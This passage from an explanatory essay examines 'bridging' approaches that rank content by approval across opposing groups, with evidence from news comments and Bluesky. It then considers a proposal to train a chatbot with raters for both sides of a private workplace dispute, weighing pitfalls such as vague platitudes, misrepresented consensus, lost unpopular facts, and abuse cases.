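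People's own reports are more encouraging. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes an experiment in which 460 news readers saw different selections of comments on the same articles. Under a political article, readers found the comments more interesting, more trustworthy and less hostile when the top ones made reasoned points or asked sincere questions. They were no more or less likely to say they would return. Some found the long, reasoned comments exhausting, and the experiment didn't measure what readers did afterwards.

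Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky in which researchers limited the influence of a small number of extreme users. People with the resulting feed saw less toxic content than people with an engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying the site more.

### Finding an opposing rater for a private chat

Many people see the same post, so a feed can collect approval from both sides. In a private chat, Tom has no vote.

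A developer could supply the missing side during training. One group of raters would read the user's account of the report, another would read Tom's, and both would rate the same replies. A reward model like the one Bakker and colleagues built could learn to predict each side's approval from that side's account. In best-of-n selection, the model would give each candidate reply one score per side, and the chatbot would send the reply whose lower score was highest. None of the experiments above trained a chatbot for private conversations in this way.

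The prediction for Tom would be the least reliable. Each member of the DeepMind groups described their own opinion, but the chatbot's only information about Tom comes from someone who is furious with him. In one test, Bakker and colleagues generated a statement without some members' opinions. Those members' agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, although they rated the statement's quality about the same. If the chatbot's guess at Tom's view is poor, its reply could similarly seem balanced to everyone except Tom.

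Developers would also have to choose a divide that is relevant to the dispute. Democrats and Republicans disagree about many political posts, but they may well agree about who deserves credit for a report. Raters who differ only in their politics could therefore all side with the user, and a reward model would count their approval as bridging.

### Vague agreement and unpopular facts

A reply can win approval from both sides by saying very little. Suppose 65% of each group in the table above would approve of "Credit can be a sensitive subject in any team." The bridging rule would rank that platitude above the question about how the report came to be presented as Tom's, because the lower of the question's two approval scores was 60%. Ovadya and Thorburn warn of the same problem on social media, where a bridging rule could promote cat videos.

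An agreed statement can also misrepresent the group's views. In a randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues, two of three people wanted at least some speed limits lowered, and the third thought limits were mostly fine. The system's statement began with the claim that speed limits were "currently appropriate", followed by a call for stricter enforcement and more education.

Unpopular facts can also lose. If the edit history shows that Tom wrote half the report, a reply that says so might win approval from 95% of the raters who usually believe the accused but only 20% of those who usually believe accusers. It would lose to the platitude under both the bridging rule and a simple average, even though only it settles the matter. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Ovadya and Thorburn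 note that approval from both sides seems to correlate with accuracy in Community Notes, but raters there are judging whether a correction is helpful. For a chatbot, it would be safer to reject inaccurate replies first and apply the bridging rule to the rest. Even then, an accurate platitude could beat an unwelcome fact unless the developer also required replies to be specific.

Two sides can also agree on something that harms a third. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice that the left and right share. At work, the user and Tom might both welcome a reply that blames an intern for leaving a name off the report.

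In some conflicts, the other side's approval shouldn't count. If a user says their partner hits them, a reply that the partner would also accept is likely to play down the violence. Developers would need to exclude such cases from a bridging reward, but they will sometimes be hard to recognise because the chatbot has only one side's account.
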